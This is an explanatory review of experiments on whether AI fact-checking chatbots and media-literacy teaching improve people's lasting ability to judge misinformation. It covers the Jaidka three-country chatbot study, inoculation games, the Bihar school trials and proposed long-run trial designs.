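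A fraction problem contains everything needed to solve it. Readers can also judge Danry's arguments from the text alone, for example by seeing that one robbery proves little about night markets. But the woman can't work out by reasoning alone whether her bank closed this morning. If a chatbot asks her who first published the photograph, the question helps only if she looks for the answer and can recognise a reliable source.

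Questions may also shift people's response bias, which here means how readily they call something fake. This is hardly an issue when learning fractions, but a chatbot that keeps asking what could be wrong with a picture may teach people to find something wrong with every picture. The maths results can't show whether a questioning assistant would help people accept accurate news as well as reject fakes.

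The maths trials might also exaggerate the danger of ready answers. A pupil who copies an answer misses practice that the lesson would otherwise have given her. But if the woman would have scrolled past the photograph without checking it, she loses no practice by asking a chatbot. People who used to search for the original source themselves and now ask for a verdict lose the most practice.

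## A questioning chatbot tested in three countries

Jaidka and colleagues ran an experiment in the United States, India and Singapore to test whether a questioning chatbot helps people judge news after they stop using it. The maths trials could not show this. Unlike the month-long MIT study, the experiment had a control group that never used the chatbot. The chatbot slightly improved people's judgments on the day, but the improvement was gone when they were tested without AI about a week later. Jaidka and colleagues also suggest that the chatbot left some people worse at judging new claims than if they had never used it, but the evidence for that is weak.

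### Real photographs with false captions

The experiment used out-of-context images, which are genuine photographs with captions that misdescribe them. According to figures Jaidka and colleagues cite from 49 fact-checking organisations, these were the most common kind of visual misinformation fact-checkers dealt with in 2026, ahead of both edited and AI-generated pictures.

In the American example, a photograph of a 2020 Amish parade in Ohio had a caption claiming that more than 200,000 Amish voters in Pennsylvania had registered to vote for Trump in 2024. In the Indian example, a picture from a story about train fares in Singapore accompanied a boast about India's new metros. In the Singaporean example, the caption on a photograph of Singapore's president with Volodymyr Zelensky identified Zelensky as New Zealand's prime minister.

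Looking for garbled lettering doesn't help with such pictures. If the woman's photograph of a closed bank is a real photograph of a different bank, she has to find out where it first appeared.

Even then, she has only learned that the photograph is no evidence for the claim. A parade in Ohio is unrelated to voter registration in Pennsylvania, but someone could accept that and still believe the number. One Indian participant told the chatbot that the image might be different but the cause of India's poor workers was still the same. Such a participant has understood the correction but could still rate the claim as truthful and lose points for it.

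### Five steps and a verdict

The researchers randomly assigned people to four groups. The control group saw unrelated news. A second group saw links to sources, a third read a written fact-check, and a fourth talked to the chatbot. All three treatment groups received the original caption of each false item and a link to the article it came from.

The chatbot was supposed to take people through five steps:

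1. Compare the picture with the caption.
2. Compare the caption with the evidence.
3. Check the source.
4. Weigh the surrounding evidence.
5. Sum up and say whether the claim is true, false or misleading.

The chatbot asked a question at each of the first four steps and moved on after the reply. This design mixes scaffolding with a verdict, because a user who contributed nothing would still get the answer at the end. The chatbot also supplied the evidence. In one published conversation, it gave the participant the original article with a summary and asked how the claim compared. The participant practiced comparing two captions but not finding the original one, which is usually the harder task at home.

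The five steps follow the logic of *SNIFFER* (2024), an AI system that detects out-of-context images and explains its verdicts. SNIFFER classified 88.4% of items correctly on a standard test, but that figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the chatbot participants used. They talked to Llama 3.1 70B, a general-purpose model from Meta, which followed a script based on SNIFFER's logic.

The chatbot taught poorly in both published conversations. When it asked an American participant to describe the Amish photograph, the participant replied, "I believe that was a good topic", and the chatbot went on to the next step. Later the participant reasoned that the march was "more truthful" because Ohio has many Amish people. The chatbot called this a good observation before pointing out that the claim was about a different state and year. When it summed up the Indian conversation, the chatbot noted that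 the original caption had nothing to do with the claim, but did not call the claim false or misleading.

Many people may not have got as far as the published examples, which have nine and eleven messages. Jaidka and colleagues count 12,912 messages in 3,823 conversations, an average of 3.4 per conversation. In Singapore, the median time on the fact-checking page was under a minute. The researchers report that at least 98% of the chatbot group in each country complied, but they counted a single exchange as compliance.

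### A small gain on the day

Participants rated how truthful and how fake each item seemed, both from 1 to 5. The researchers combined the two ratings into a discernment score:

false item: score = ((6 − truthful rating) + fake rating) / 2

true item: score = (truthful rating + (6 − fake rating)) / 2

A perfect judge scores 5, and someone who answers 3 to everything scores 3.

| | Discernment, 1 to 5 | Willingness to share false claims, 1 to 5 |
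|---|---|---|
| Control | 3.21 | 2.70 |
| Links | 3.22 | 2.54 |
| Written explanation | 3.23 | 2.56 |
| Chatbot | 3.27 | 2.54 |

Only the chatbot produced a statistically significant gain in discernment (d = 0.097, p = .023). With an effect of that size, a randomly chosen chatbot user would outscore a randomly chosen member of the control group about 53% of the time. The comparison covers about 2,200 of the nearly 4,300 people the researchers assigned to the four groups.

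The gain is surprisingly small, even though people had just seen the original captions of the items they were rating. In an earlier test of SNIFFER's written explanations, people who had taken a false item for real changed their minds in 87% of cases. Short, clumsy conversations probably explain some of the difference. Another reason may be that people can still believe some of the claims after they learn where the picture came from.

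It is also unclear whether conversing with the chatbot helped more than reading the written explanation. Jaidka and colleagues compared each treatment only with the control group. The chatbot's average was 0.03 points above the written explanation's, a gap that could easily be chance, and in Singapore the written explanation did slightly better.

All three treatments reduced people's willingness to share false claims by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. The links had as much effect as the chatbot, although they had hardly changed what people believed. Perhaps people had just become more cautious. The researchers measured willingness to share only for false items, so they can't tell whether people also became less willing to share true ones. Before the final questions, they had also told the treatment groups that they had seen "many true and false news" items, which could have made people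 hesitate. Willingness to share fell in India and Singapore but not in the United States, where the study ran in the weeks before the 2024 presidential election.

### A fading gain or a loss

About a week later, the researchers matched 2,142 returning participants, roughly half of those first assigned, to their earlier answers. They calculated how much each group's discernment had changed and subtracted the change in the control group.

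In Singapore, for example, the researchers' model implies that the control group scored about 0.32 points higher in the second session without any help, presumably because the new items were easier. The chatbot group's score rose by only about 0.22 points. The decline that Jaidka and colleagues describe is therefore relative to the control group.

The table shows these changes next to the immediate gains. The gains come from an analysis of individual ratings, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the averages above.

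| Compared with control | Gain on the day | Change over the next week | The two added together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links | +0.004 | +0.017 | +0.021 |
| Written explanation | +0.017 | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Chatbot | +0.073 | −0.100 | −0.027 |

The chatbot group's decline of 0.100 points was not statistically significant (p = .090), and its 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 0.22 to a rise of about 0.02. Even if the decline is real, most of it may be the fading of a temporary gain. If the chatbot had helped people for a day and had no lasting effect, the decline over the week would have been 0.073 points. The remaining 0.027 points, which could reflect harm, are far smaller than the margin of error.

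Adding the columns gives only a rough answer, because the gain is based on everyone in the first session and the change only on the half who returned. The researchers also used a different statistical model for each. Jaidka and colleagues do not report the groups' average scores in the second session, which would show directly whether chatbot users had fallen below the control group.

The same reasoning undercuts their conclusion that conversation produces especially shallow learning. They base it on the decline being larger for richer, more interactive treatments, smallest for links and largest for the chatbot. But the gains were in the same order, so people who had seen only links had no improvement to lose.

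Jaidka and colleagues describe the result in India as negative transfer, meaning that practice on one set of claims made people worse at judging others. Their evidence is that scores in India fell about as much on new claims as on repeated ones. However, they measured the decline from people's scores on claims the chatbot had just corrected. Someone who learned only the truth about those claims would judge new claims a week later as well as if she had never used the chatbot, but her score would still be lower than it was just after the corrections. We should therefore expect a decline on new claims if nothing transferred. To show negative transfer, the decline would have to be clearly larger than the original gain.

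In India the decline was larger, at 0.163 points against a gain of 0.065, but it was not statistically significant (p = .075). Indian participants also had little measurable ability to lose, since their control group averaged 3.03 in the first session, almost what it would have scored by answering 3 to everything.

### Three countries, different answers

Jaidka and colleagues measured the chatbot's lasting effect in several ways, and the results differ a good deal.

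| Chatbot against control | United States | India | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change from the average of all first-session items | −0.007 (p = .94) | −0.163 (p = .075) | −0.145 (p = .24) |
| Change from the last false item in the first session | +0.054 (p = .76) | −0.528 (p = .0008) | not reported |
| Score on items late in the second session | +0.417 (p = .064) | −0.116 (p = .086) | −0.033 (p = .78) |

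The chatbot group's 0.528-point decline in India is the strongest evidence of harm, but it is oddly large, about eight times the chatbot's immediate gain there. By the same measure, people in India who had only seen links or a written explanation also declined, by 0.24 and 0.26 points, though neither treatment had noticeably improved their judgment. These declines may come from the measure itself, which starts from a single false item. Anyone who has become generally suspicious will do well on that item, but the same suspicion would have lowered their scores in the second session if it included true items.

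On the last measure, the American estimate is in the opposite direction from the Indian one and more than three times as large. Jaidka and colleagues treat the Indian estimate as evidence of a decline but discount the American one because their other American results show no consistent effect. A formal test found no sign that the chatbot's effect differed between countries (p = .77). They reasonably pool the data on this basis, but the test result also weakens the case for explaining the Indian result separately.

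Some people saw items in the second session that they had already seen in the first. In the United States, all three treatment groups did better on these than the control group, by between 0.45 and 0.58 points. The researchers attribute this to the general benefit of seeing a claim twice. But the control group had also seen those claims twice, without the corrections, so that benefit should have largely cancelled out. A simpler explanation is that Americans remembered the corrections for a week, whichever form they came in. In Singapore, chatbot users did significantly worse than the control group on repeated items (51 people compared with 62, p = .015). There is no obvious reason why the same chatbot would help people remember corrections in one country and worsen their performance in another, so at least one of these results may be due to chance.

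The country-by-country estimates and the split between repeated and new items make 33 tests, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The Indian result (p = .0008) would remain significant after a strict correction for that many tests, so it is unlikely to be due to chance, but it is unclear what it measures.

Jaidka and colleagues also calculate statistical power, the chance that a study of a given size will detect an effect if it exists. Power was 49% for the pooled decline, and reaching the customary 80% would take two to three times as many people. For the −0.528 result it was 92%, which they treat as a sign that the result is real. But they calculated power from the observed effects, and by that method a low p-value always produces a high figure, so the 92% adds no evidence beyond the p-value.

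### When suspicion counts as discernment

Jaidka and colleagues write that their score can't reward people for rating every claim as accurate. That is true when most of the claims are false, but in that case someone who rates every claim as fake would score very well. The score separates discernment from general suspicion only if people see equal numbers of true and false claims.

The paper does not report how many of the six items were true. It describes all six as fake news in one place but explains how true items were scored in another. Participants in India saw only two or three of the six, so some may have judged no true items.

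Suppose five items were false and one was true, and the chatbot made people more suspicious of everything. If each item's score moved 0.1 points towards "fake", people would gain 0.1 on each of the five false items and lose 0.1 on the true one. Their average would rise by 0.067 points, nearly all of the chatbot's immediate effect, even though they were no better at telling true from false.

If the same people judged two true and two false items a week later and were as suspicious as before, their gains on false items and losses on true ones would cancel, and their advantage over the control group would disappear. The researchers would record a decline although nobody had changed. Whether this happened depends on the mix of items in each session, and publishing separate scores for true and false items would settle the question.

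### Trust in place of practice

Jaidka and colleagues attribute the lack of lasting benefit to the conversation itself. People tend to treat a machine that talks to them somewhat as they would a person, and they take a quick reply, a confident tone and apparent thoroughness as signs of reliability. They then trust the verdict without practicing the method that led to it. A list of links lacks these cues, so readers have to do more of the checking themselves.

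An experiment by Liao and Sundar, which McVerry describes, independently supports the part about trust. A more conversational chatbot made people less inclined to think of it as a machine without human intuition, and they believed it more even when it was badly wrong. But the experiment did not test what people could do later on their own.

Jaidka and colleagues did not measure trust in the chatbot either. Their closest measure, people's confidence in their own judgments, did not rise in the chatbot group and fell slightly in India. They quote closing messages such as "I will accept this as fact", but only 76 of 6,280 logged conversations ended with a substantive reply. People who spend less than a minute on a fact-check may fail to learn from it because they are barely paying attention, whether or not they trust it.

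Neither explanation accounts for people doing worse than the control group. Someone who trusted a verdict and skipped the practice would have learned nothing, just like the control group. Jaidka and colleagues point out that the month-long study by Rani and colleagues also found a decline. In both studies, though, the estimate that came closest to measuring lasting unaided skill was not statistically significant.

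Making people judge before they see the verdict may not be enough to build skill either. In an experiment reported in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026), 552 American adults practised on ten health claims. Some saw the AI's answer first. Others saw evidence and had to judge the claim before the AI revealed the same answer. About eight days later, 474 of them judged 16 new claims with evidence but no AI. Those who had judged first during practice did no better than those who had seen the answer first, and may have done worse (odds ratio 0.79, p = .052). If the answer-first group got 70% of the new claims right, that ratio would put the other group at about 65%. This comparison cannot show whether either group improved, because everyone in the experiment practised.

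### Taking the help away gradually

Jaidka and colleagues propose a chatbot that teaches through several claims, spaced out over time. It demonstrates the whole method once, then leaves out more steps with each new claim. With the first picture, it might find the original photograph and show the woman how it did so. With the second, it might ask her to run the image search herself. By the fourth, it might say nothing until she had given her own verdict and evidence. The researchers did not test this design, which they borrowed from cognitive apprenticeship, a theory of teaching in which an expert demonstrates a task, supports the learner's attempts and then withdraws.

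Research on physical skills gives the idea some support. According to one theory of how people learn movements, strong guidance improves their performance during practice but can leave them dependent on it. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Scaffolding to Internalization*, used this theory to build a practice dummy that guides the depth and rhythm of people's chest compressions and reduces the guidance in three stages. One instructor they interviewed said novices usually keep a steady rhythm with a metronome but quickly drift once it stops. However, chest compressions have a fixed target depth of 5 to 6 centimetres, while the right way to check a photograph varies from one image to another.

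Withdrawing help on a fixed schedule can hurt learning. *A pilot meta-analysis of computer-based scaffolding in STEM education* found larger learning effects in studies where the help never faded than in those where it faded on a fixed schedule. The studies differed in other ways too, so the schedule may not be the reason. But the American participant who called the Amish photograph a good topic had not managed the first step, and a chatbot that dropped that step from the next lesson would have made the lesson harder for no benefit.

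The alternative is to let the learner's progress decide how much help the tutor gives. Hou, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Scaffolding Needs Contingency*, built a programming tutor that starts by pointing to where an answer can be found. If the learner doesn't use that, it gives a specific hint, then a contrasting example, and finally the answer to that one decision. As soon as the learner uses the help, the tutor goes back to the lightest kind. The 131 adults who tried it found it less frustrating than a tutor that only asked questions. It also gave away the full answer less often, in one session in 16 compared with one in six. These results cover only the sessions, so they don't show what people could do alone afterwards.

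Even this tutor needs information about the learner, and Hou and colleagues found that learners often did not answer its questions. It could still track changes to their programs, though. A fact-checking chatbot usually receives only what the user types, so it can't easily tell whether a short reply means the user has understood, lost interest or gone to look for the source.

The chatbot would also have to teach the same person several times, because it can't gradually withdraw its help from someone who doesn't come back. Most people in the sample of Grok users appeared only once. Someone worried about her savings needs an answer at once, so the chatbot would have to keep its exercises for claims that matter less to her, and she is least likely to spend time on those.

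## Teaching people to check claims themselves

Nobody has yet tested a fact-checking chatbot that gradually withdraws its help, but researchers have measured the effects of ordinary teaching, sometimes months later. Their results show how much unaided skill people can gain when teaching is the only aim, which is a fair standard for any assistant whose makers say it builds skill. In the main methods, learners leave the page and search elsewhere, practise recognising manipulation, or read a short list of warning signs.

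### Leaving the page

Reading laterally means spending little time on an unfamiliar web page and opening new tabs to find out what other sources say about it, as professional fact-checkers do. *Improving college students’ fact-checking strategies through lateral reading instruction* contrasts this with checklists such as the CRAAP test (currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose), which keep readers on the page. A dishonest site can pass much of a checklist because its owners choose its date, its design and what it says about them, but they have less control over what other people write. The woman with the photograph of the closed bank would read laterally by looking for news about the bank and earlier copies of the picture.

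In *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (2021), Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues trained high school teachers in an urban American district to teach lateral reading. The teachers gave six one-hour lessons over three months in a compulsory government course. Their students became significantly better at judging the credibility of online content, according to the researchers' summary.

The effects of shorter lessons seem to fade. In an earlier study, a Swedish workshop called News Evaluator improved pupils' judgments by 0.65 standard deviations soon afterwards. Nygren and Efimova (2025) looked for longer-term effects in *Investigating the long-term impact of misinformation interventions in upper secondary education*. Some classes at a Swedish school spent about half an hour on the workshop, others played an educational game called Bad News, and a control group did neither. Three months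 later, neither activity had significantly improved pupils' ability to judge news, and the workshop group did not report using digital tools to check news more often.

The final analysis covered 459 pupils instead of the planned 1,000, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit, but it would probably have detected a lasting effect as large as the earlier one. Nygren and Efimova also cite research indicating that lateral reading can lead people who know little about a subject to "evidence" from poor sources.

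### Practising on weakened fakes

Inoculation is modeled on vaccination. People see a weakened form of manipulation and learn how it works, and should then be able to resist the real thing. In the game Bad News, players run a fake news operation and try to gain followers while staying credible. They learn six techniques: discrediting opponents, using emotional language, setting groups against each other, impersonating people, spreading conspiracy theories and trolling.

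In *Technique-based inoculation against real-world misinformation*, Roozenbeek, Traberg and van der Linden (2022) asked 1,216 players to rate the reliability of nine posts before and after the 15-minute game. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating of misinformation fell from 2.58 to 2.22 (d = 0.37). The average rating of real news also fell, from 5.35 to 5.18 (d = 0.10), so the gap between the two widened by only 0.18 points.

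This test used real posts from the internet, whereas earlier ones had mostly used posts researchers had made up. But it had no control group, players rated the same posts twice, and only two of the nine posts were real news. A second experiment, with 972 players, used false headlines that did not rely on any of the six techniques. The benefit was much smaller (d = 0.10), so players had mostly learned to spot the techniques the game had shown them.

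Roozenbeek and colleagues cite evidence that the effect can last 13 weeks if players get regular "booster shots". That evidence comes from experiments that Rakoen Maertens and colleagues published in 2021, in which people played either Bad News or Tetris. The boosters were further rounds of rating headlines. When the researchers left two months between tests, the effect was no longer significant. Rating headlines again apparently helped players remember what they had learned by making them recall it.

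### Better judgment or more doubt

Critics of inoculation argue that it mainly makes people more suspicious. The disagreement is partly about measurement, because the usual score, belief in true items minus belief in false ones, can rise even when people have not become better at telling true from false.

Suppose people believe 90% of true headlines and 40% of false ones, a gap of 50 percentage points and a d′ of about 1.5. If they then become more suspicious of all headlines, so that their threshold for believing one rises by half a standard deviation while d′ stays the same, they will believe about 78% of the true headlines and 23% of the false ones. The gap grows to nearly 56 points, although they are no better at telling the two apart.

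In 2023, Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham reanalysed studies of inoculation games by estimating how often a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one. This measure doesn't depend on the person's threshold for calling an item true. The two researchers found that the games made people more sceptical but no better at telling true items from false ones. In a 2024 trial led by Gordon Pennycook, inoculation against emotional manipulation improved discernment only when people also got a prompt to think about accuracy.

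Proponents of inoculation, including Stephan Lewandowsky and Sander van der Linden, replied in 2026 with a meta-analysis that also used signal detection theory. It found that inoculation does improve discrimination, according to *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2026). Both sides could be right if the average gain is small, since a handful of studies could easily miss it.

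### Tips for spotting AI images

Tips are the easiest form of teaching for a platform or chatbot to add. *Specific media literacy tips improve AI-generated visual misinformation discernment* (Guo, Swire-Thompson and Hu, 2025) tested two sets of three tips on 1,012 Americans. The specific tips were to look for abnormal details such as extra fingers, for incoherent text, and for a sharp foreground against a blurry background. The general tips, adapted from Facebook's, were to be sceptical, to notice emotional language and to check whether images are authentic. A control group saw no tips.

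Everyone then rated 20 real headlines with real photographs and 20 false ones with AI-generated images, from 0 (definitely false) to 10 (definitely true).

| | Belief in false headlines | Belief in real headlines | Median d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tips | 4.35 | 4.90 | 0.25 |
| General tips | 3.84 | 4.42 | 0.30 |
| Specific tips | 3.62 | 4.40 | 0.40 |

The general tips lowered belief in real headlines almost as much as in false ones, so their effect was almost entirely a change in response bias. The specific tips lowered belief in false headlines by 0.73 points and in real ones by 0.50, so discernment improved slightly. For someone with no bias towards either answer, a rise in d′ from 0.25 to 0.40 would increase the share of headlines judged correctly from about 55% to 58%.

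People with the specific tips also took about two seconds longer over each headline, so they may have been examining the pictures more closely. They rated the headlines right after reading the tips, and nobody tested them again. Only half of the AI-generated images had any of the features the tips described. Tips like the one about incoherent text also go out of date as image generators improve.

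### A playbook of persuasion

Learning to recognize persuasion techniques may stay useful for longer than learning to spot flaws in images. Guo, Ye and colleagues used a language model to label the techniques in 214,646 professionally fact-checked claims in 51 languages. Appeals to authority and appeals to emotion each appeared in about 65% of the claims. Conspiracy theories tended to appear alongside fabricated information and appeals to fear.

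The researchers turned these patterns into a briefing and tested it on 749 Americans in July 2026. It described 13 groups of strategies, how common each was and which tended to go together. Participants then practised identifying the strategies in three claims and got feedback. The full version added a reminder that a persuasive technique doesn't make a claim false. Other participants got the strategies without the reminder, the reminder alone, a prompt to think about accuracy, or nothing.

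Everyone then rated how believable they found 20 claims, 7 true and 13 false, from 1 to 7.

| Briefing | True claims | False claims | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.08 | 3.03 | 2.05 |
| Reminder only | 5.08 | 3.12 | 1.96 |
| Accuracy prompt | 5.09 | 2.92 | 2.17 |
| Strategies only | 5.09 | 2.94 | 2.15 |
| Strategies and reminder | 5.08 | 2.80 | 2.28 |

Neither of the main comparisons was statistically significant. The full briefing widened the gap by 0.23 points compared with no briefing (p = .39 after correction for multiple tests) and by 0.32 compared with the reminder alone (p = .21). On a secondary measure, the chance of rating a true claim above a false one rose from 76% to 80% (p = .047). That result is fragile, because p was .20 before the researchers excluded three people who had entered through a leaked survey link.

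The full briefing was more promising for claims on topics that people said they did not know, where it widened the gap by 0.42 points (95% confidence interval, 0.03 to 0.80), compared with 0.04 on familiar topics (−0.43 to 0.50). In a planned test, the effect of the briefings depended on familiarity (p = .0004), but the test covered all five conditions at once, and the two intervals overlap a good deal. If the difference is real, it is useful, because people have most reason to ask a chatbot about unfamiliar claims.

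The evidence on cynicism is stronger. Belief in true claims was nearly the same in every group, and the data rule out a drop of more than about a fifth of a standard deviation among people given the full briefing. Both sets of image tips had lowered belief in real headlines by about twice that much. The reminder may not be the reason, though, because people who learned the strategies without it believed true claims just as much.

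But the test probably favoured the briefing. GPT-4o wrote all the false claims, and the researchers had given it material from the playbook for about four in five of them. The true claims were mostly dry, such as how many police agencies had contributed to the FBI's crime statistics. Real news often quotes authorities and describes frightening events, so knowing the strategies might help less with it, or might make people doubt more of it. More people also dropped out of the two groups briefed on the strategies (15%, compared with 8% in the other groups), so those who stayed may have been more patient.

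Language models showed the clearest gains in the paper. GPT-4o-mini, answering as simulated Americans, had a gap of 0.77 points without a briefing and 2.06 with the full one, about the same as the 2.05 for people who had no briefing. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, did worse when it was given the strategies without the reminder, because it started doubting true claims.

In a final experiment, the playbook helped GPT-4o write falsehoods that simulated readers found more believable, but briefing those readers more than cancelled the advantage. The experiment included no true claims, so the briefed readers may have become more suspicious of all claims rather than better at spotting false ones. Together, the experiments show that the playbook can improve a language model's judgments. An average benefit for people remains unproven, and nobody has tested whether any benefit lasts.

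### From one hour to four months in Bihar

Two trials in the same Indian state suggest that the amount of teaching matters. In *Educative Interventions to Combat Misinformation* (Badrinathan, 2020), trainers visited people's homes in the city of Gaya for up to an hour during the 2019 election. They showed people how to trace a picture with a reverse image search and how to use a fact-checking website. They also corrected four false political stories and left a flyer with tips. A control group learned about plastic pollution instead.

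Right after the visit, fewer than 5% of people misjudged either of two stories the trainers had just corrected. About two weeks later, the 1,224 participants judged 12 false stories and 2 true ones, and the trained group was no better than the control group at identifying the false ones. The trainers had corrected some beliefs but had not measurably improved people's ability to spot false stories.

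There was not much room to improve, because participants recognised an average of 9.9 of the 12 false stories. Badrinathan did not record whether anyone had used the new tools in the meantime. The average effect of training also obscures a political split. Training led people who did not support the ruling party to recognise 0.28 more of the false stories favouring it, while the party's supporters recognised 0.14 fewer. An election may have been a bad time to teach people to doubt their own side, and Badrinathan suggests that campaign workers knocking on the same doors made the training visit less memorable.

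She and three colleagues later tested a much more intensive program in *Countering Misinformation Early* (Amar, Badrinathan and colleagues, 2025), which enrolled about 13,500 pupils aged 13 to 18 in 583 villages. In half the villages, pupils could attend four 90-minute classes over 14 weeks, with homework in between. They learned about bias, how to judge sources and when to share a story, and they acted out conversations with relatives who had passed on false claims. Pupils in the other villages took English classes on the same schedule.

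In the weeks after the course, pupils who had been offered it scored 0.32 standard deviations higher than the other pupils at telling true health claims from false ones. About four months after the course, the researchers phoned 2,059 pupils from both groups and found an advantage of 0.26. They also asked about political stories that had spread during the 2024 election, which the classes had not covered, and found an advantage of 0.31. This last result is good evidence that the skill transferred to a new subject, and the advantage did not depend on which party a pupil's family probably supported.

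At first, the course also made pupils slightly more doubtful of true health claims. Amar and colleagues call this a reasonable trade-off in a place where people believe nearly everything they hear. Four months later, that extra doubt was no longer detectable, but pupils still believed false claims less, whereas general suspicion would have lowered belief in both.

A lasting gain of about a quarter of a standard deviation is modest, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The questioning chatbot tested in three countries produced a smaller gain, which disappeared within about a week. The comparison is rough because the chatbot's users were adults who spent minutes with it, while these pupils attended an average of three classes.

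### What makes a gain last

The later Bihar trial ran longer than the earlier one, but it also taught teenagers rather than adults, used health examples instead of political ones, and had a government agency's backing. The teachers of the misinformation classes included journalists and fact-checkers, while the English teachers came from a separate pool. Nobody can therefore say how much of the benefit came from spreading the classes out.

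Spacing is still a plausible part of the explanation. Each class reviewed earlier material after a gap of two or three weeks, when pupils would have begun to forget it. Amar and colleagues found no effect among pupils who attended fewer than two classes, and for most outcomes they found one only among pupils who attended at least three, although keener pupils probably attended more often. The repeated tests that sustained the effect of Bad News also support this explanation, and they took much less time than a class.

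People also have to keep practising outside the lesson. The Swedish pupils who learned to check news did not report doing it more often three months later, and people are likely to forget a method they never use. They also need new examples, because someone who practises on one kind of fake may learn to recognise only that kind. The pupils in Bihar could judge unfamiliar political stories but did no better than the control group on a test of the biases they had studied, so they had learned a skill they could not necessarily describe.

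The case for feedback rests more on general research about learning than on these trials, none of which compared the same lessons with and without feedback. Feedback is also the part of the lessons that a chatbot could supply most easily. Once a week, it could show the woman a new picture, genuine or fake, ask her to find out where it came from, and then tell her whether she was right.

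## How long-run effects on skill could be measured

The second Bihar trial tested pupils four months after their course and compared them with pupils who had never taken it. Nobody seems to have run a similar comparison for people who check claims with AI, and the longest study of them so far lasted a month. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) proposes a way to design such trials. The design is meant for medical aids, such as a program that tells a doctor whether a scan shows disease, but most of the reasoning also applies to fact-checking.

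### Four effects of one aid

A person's accuracy on a given day can depend on whether she has the AI that day and whether she has used it before. Y(h, a) is a group's average accuracy that day, where h is 1 if people had the AI every time before and 0 if they never had it, and a is 1 if they have it that day and 0 if they don't. This gives four averages, shown here with invented numbers for people who have been in a trial for a year.

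| | AI today | No AI today |
|---|---|---|
| Had AI all year | Y(1, 1) = 84% | Y(1, 0) = 55% |
| Never had AI | Y(0, 1) = 88% | Y(0, 0) = 60% |

Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, each the difference between two of these averages.

| Effect | Formula | What it compares | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global, τ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 0) | Always having AI with never having it | +24 points |
| Immediate, δ | Y(0, 1) − Y(0, 0) | Getting AI for the first time today with never having it | +28 |
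| Habituation, Δ | Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) | Always having AI with getting it for the first time today | −4 |
| Skilling, λ | Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) | Losing AI today after always having it with never having it | −5 |

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects (τ = δ + Δ), so a trial that reports only the global effect can hide a negative habituation effect. In the example, the chatbot still helps after a year, but helps regular users less than new ones. Regular users may have stopped catching its mistakes, or grown tired of it and begun ignoring good advice. Researchers can't tell which from the numbers alone, so Wang and Baiocchi recommend interviewing people as well. The opposite pattern, a negative δ and a positive Δ, would mean that people do worse with the chatbot at first but learn to use it.

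The skilling effect is the one relevant to deskilling. Liu's experiments with fractions measured something like it after a few minutes of AI use. The month-long MIT study couldn't measure it because everyone in the published analysis used the chatbot.

A negative λ isn't enough to establish deskilling, though, because Wang and Baiocchi define it for the first decision after the AI is removed. A drop in performance then could also come from a lapse in effort or the awkwardness of changing methods, so researchers would have to keep testing people. If performance recovers within a month, one of those is the more likely cause. If it is still lower after three months, lost skill becomes a much better explanation.

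### Staggered starts and removals

Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" trial to estimate all four effects. Medical researchers use stepped wedge trials, in which everyone eventually gets a treatment but groups start at different times. The double version also takes the treatment away at different times, and includes one group that always has the AI and one that never does. A trial with three periods has six groups.

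| Group | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always AI | AI | AI | AI |
| Never AI | None | None | None |
| Start in period 2 | None | AI | AI |
| Start in period 3 | None | None | AI |
| Removal in period 2 | AI | None | None |
| Removal in period 3 | AI | AI | None |

In period 3, researchers would estimate λ by comparing people who have just lost access to the AI with people who never had it. In period 2, people due to start using the AI in period 3 can serve as extra controls.

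The design leaves few people in some groups. Wang and Baiocchi derive a formula for dividing participants that minimizes the worst-case combined error in the four estimates. For 1,000 people and five periods, it assigns about 148 to the never-AI group, 124 to the always-AI group, 424 to the staggered starts and 304 to the staggered removals. Only about 88 people would lose the AI in the last period, when any loss of skill should be greatest.

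A cheaper and common alternative is to switch the AI on for a random subset of decisions. But this makes every participant a part-time user, so the trial can't show how full-time users or non-users would behave. Suppose an AI is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and long use makes people 20 percentage points likelier to give its answer. In Wang and Baiocchi's model, a long trial that shows the AI on half of the decisions would understate its benefit by 8 points, because participants would develop the habit of following it only half as strongly. If AI use also weakened unaided judgment, that would push the estimated benefit up. The Polish colonoscopy researchers suspect that this effect led earlier trials to exaggerate AI's benefits.

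The double wedge avoids both problems but needs many more people. In one set of simulations, Wang and Baiocchi compared the two designs' total error in estimating the global effect. The double wedge had less error with more than about 175 participants when habit raised agreement with the AI by up to 20 points, but it needed nearly 3,700 participants when habit raised agreement by only 5 points.

Few existing trials come close to measuring long-run effects on skill. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI and other algorithmic aids, published between January 2023 and June 2026, in which people used the aid more than once. The median trial had 89 decision-makers, each making 28 decisions. Only 51 trials (18.6%) examined whether the effect changed with repeated use or lasted after the aid was removed. That count is approximate because an AI tool did the search and only one person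 checked the data it extracted. The count also covers both questions, so well under 51 trials may have tested people after removing the aid.

### A year-long trial of AI fact-checking

A trial of fact-checking doesn't need the full double wedge. Researchers could randomly assign people to seven groups. One group would have no AI all year, three would use a chatbot with a verdict design, and three would use a chatbot with a scaffolding design.

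| Group | Months 1–6 | Months 7–12 | Assisted test at the end of month 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | None | None | Takes it without AI |
| Full year | AI | AI | Takes it with AI |
| Early removal | AI | None | Takes it without AI |
| Late start | None | None | Takes it with AI for the first time |

The assisted test would measure the global, immediate and habituation effects of each chatbot. Everyone would then lose access and take unaided tests on new claims a day, a month and three months later. The gap between the full-year and no-AI groups on each unaided test would be the skilling effect at that point. The early-removal groups would take the same kind of tests from month 6 on, to show whether six months of use harms skill less than twelve and whether people recover.

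Both chatbots should use the same model and the same search engine, so that they differ only in how they respond. Otherwise the trial would have the same weakness as the Turkish maths experiment, whose two chatbots differed in accuracy as well as in how they responded.

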